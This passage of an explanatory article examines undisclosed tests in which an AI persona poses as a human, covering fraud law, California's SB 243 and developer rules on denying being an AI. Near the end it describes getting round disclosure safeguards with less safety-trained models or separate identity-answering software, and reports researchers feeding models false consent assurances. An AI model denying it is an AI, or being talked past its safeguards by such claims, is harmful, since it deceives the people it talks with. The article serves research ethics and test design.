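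Most undisclosed tests would fall outside this wording. Giving up part of a study bonus isn't buying goods or services, and changing an opinion about tuition fees isn't voting in an election. A test that sold participants a real product, or tried to influence their votes during a campaign, would be much riskier legally. Anna's plea for £40 might not be covered either, since she is asking for a gift. Fraud law would still apply to a real scammer.

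California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, could matter more for long friendships. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to clearly disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which fairly describes the model in the WhatsApp study. The law excludes bots used only for "internal research", but it is doubtful that a study of outside volunteers qualifies. A tester should get legal advice before recruiting Californians for such a study.

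### When the model should not deny being an AI

Even a lawful and approved test can conflict with the rules that developers set for their own models. Under Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, a business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. A participant who asks whether Anna is real is asking sincerely, unlike a user who sets up a role-play and asks a character whether it is human.

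Advance consent doesn't clearly remove the conflict. The participant has agreed to some deception, as a player in a game might, but didn't invent Anna and sincerely wants to know whether Anna is an AI. The most natural reading is that Claude should still admit to being one.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, creates a similar tension. It makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how models should behave, within boundaries OpenAI sets, and also lists honesty and transparency among its main values. The tester intends the model to pass as Anna, but the participant wants an honest answer.

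Testers can get around such rules by using a version of the model with less safety training, or by having separate software answer any question about identity. Either method measures what a fraudster could do after defeating the safeguard, or with a model that never had one, but not what the released model would do for a fraudster who simply asked. Testers should therefore also run the released model and count how often it discloses that it is an AI, particularly because instructions to hide this have often worked.

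Testers might also be tempted to mislead the model. In the Reddit experiment, researchers reportedly told the models that users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy, but the users had not consented. If a model cooperates only because it has been told that everyone agreed, the test usefully shows that a false assurance can override its training, but the researchers should then actually get the participants' consent.
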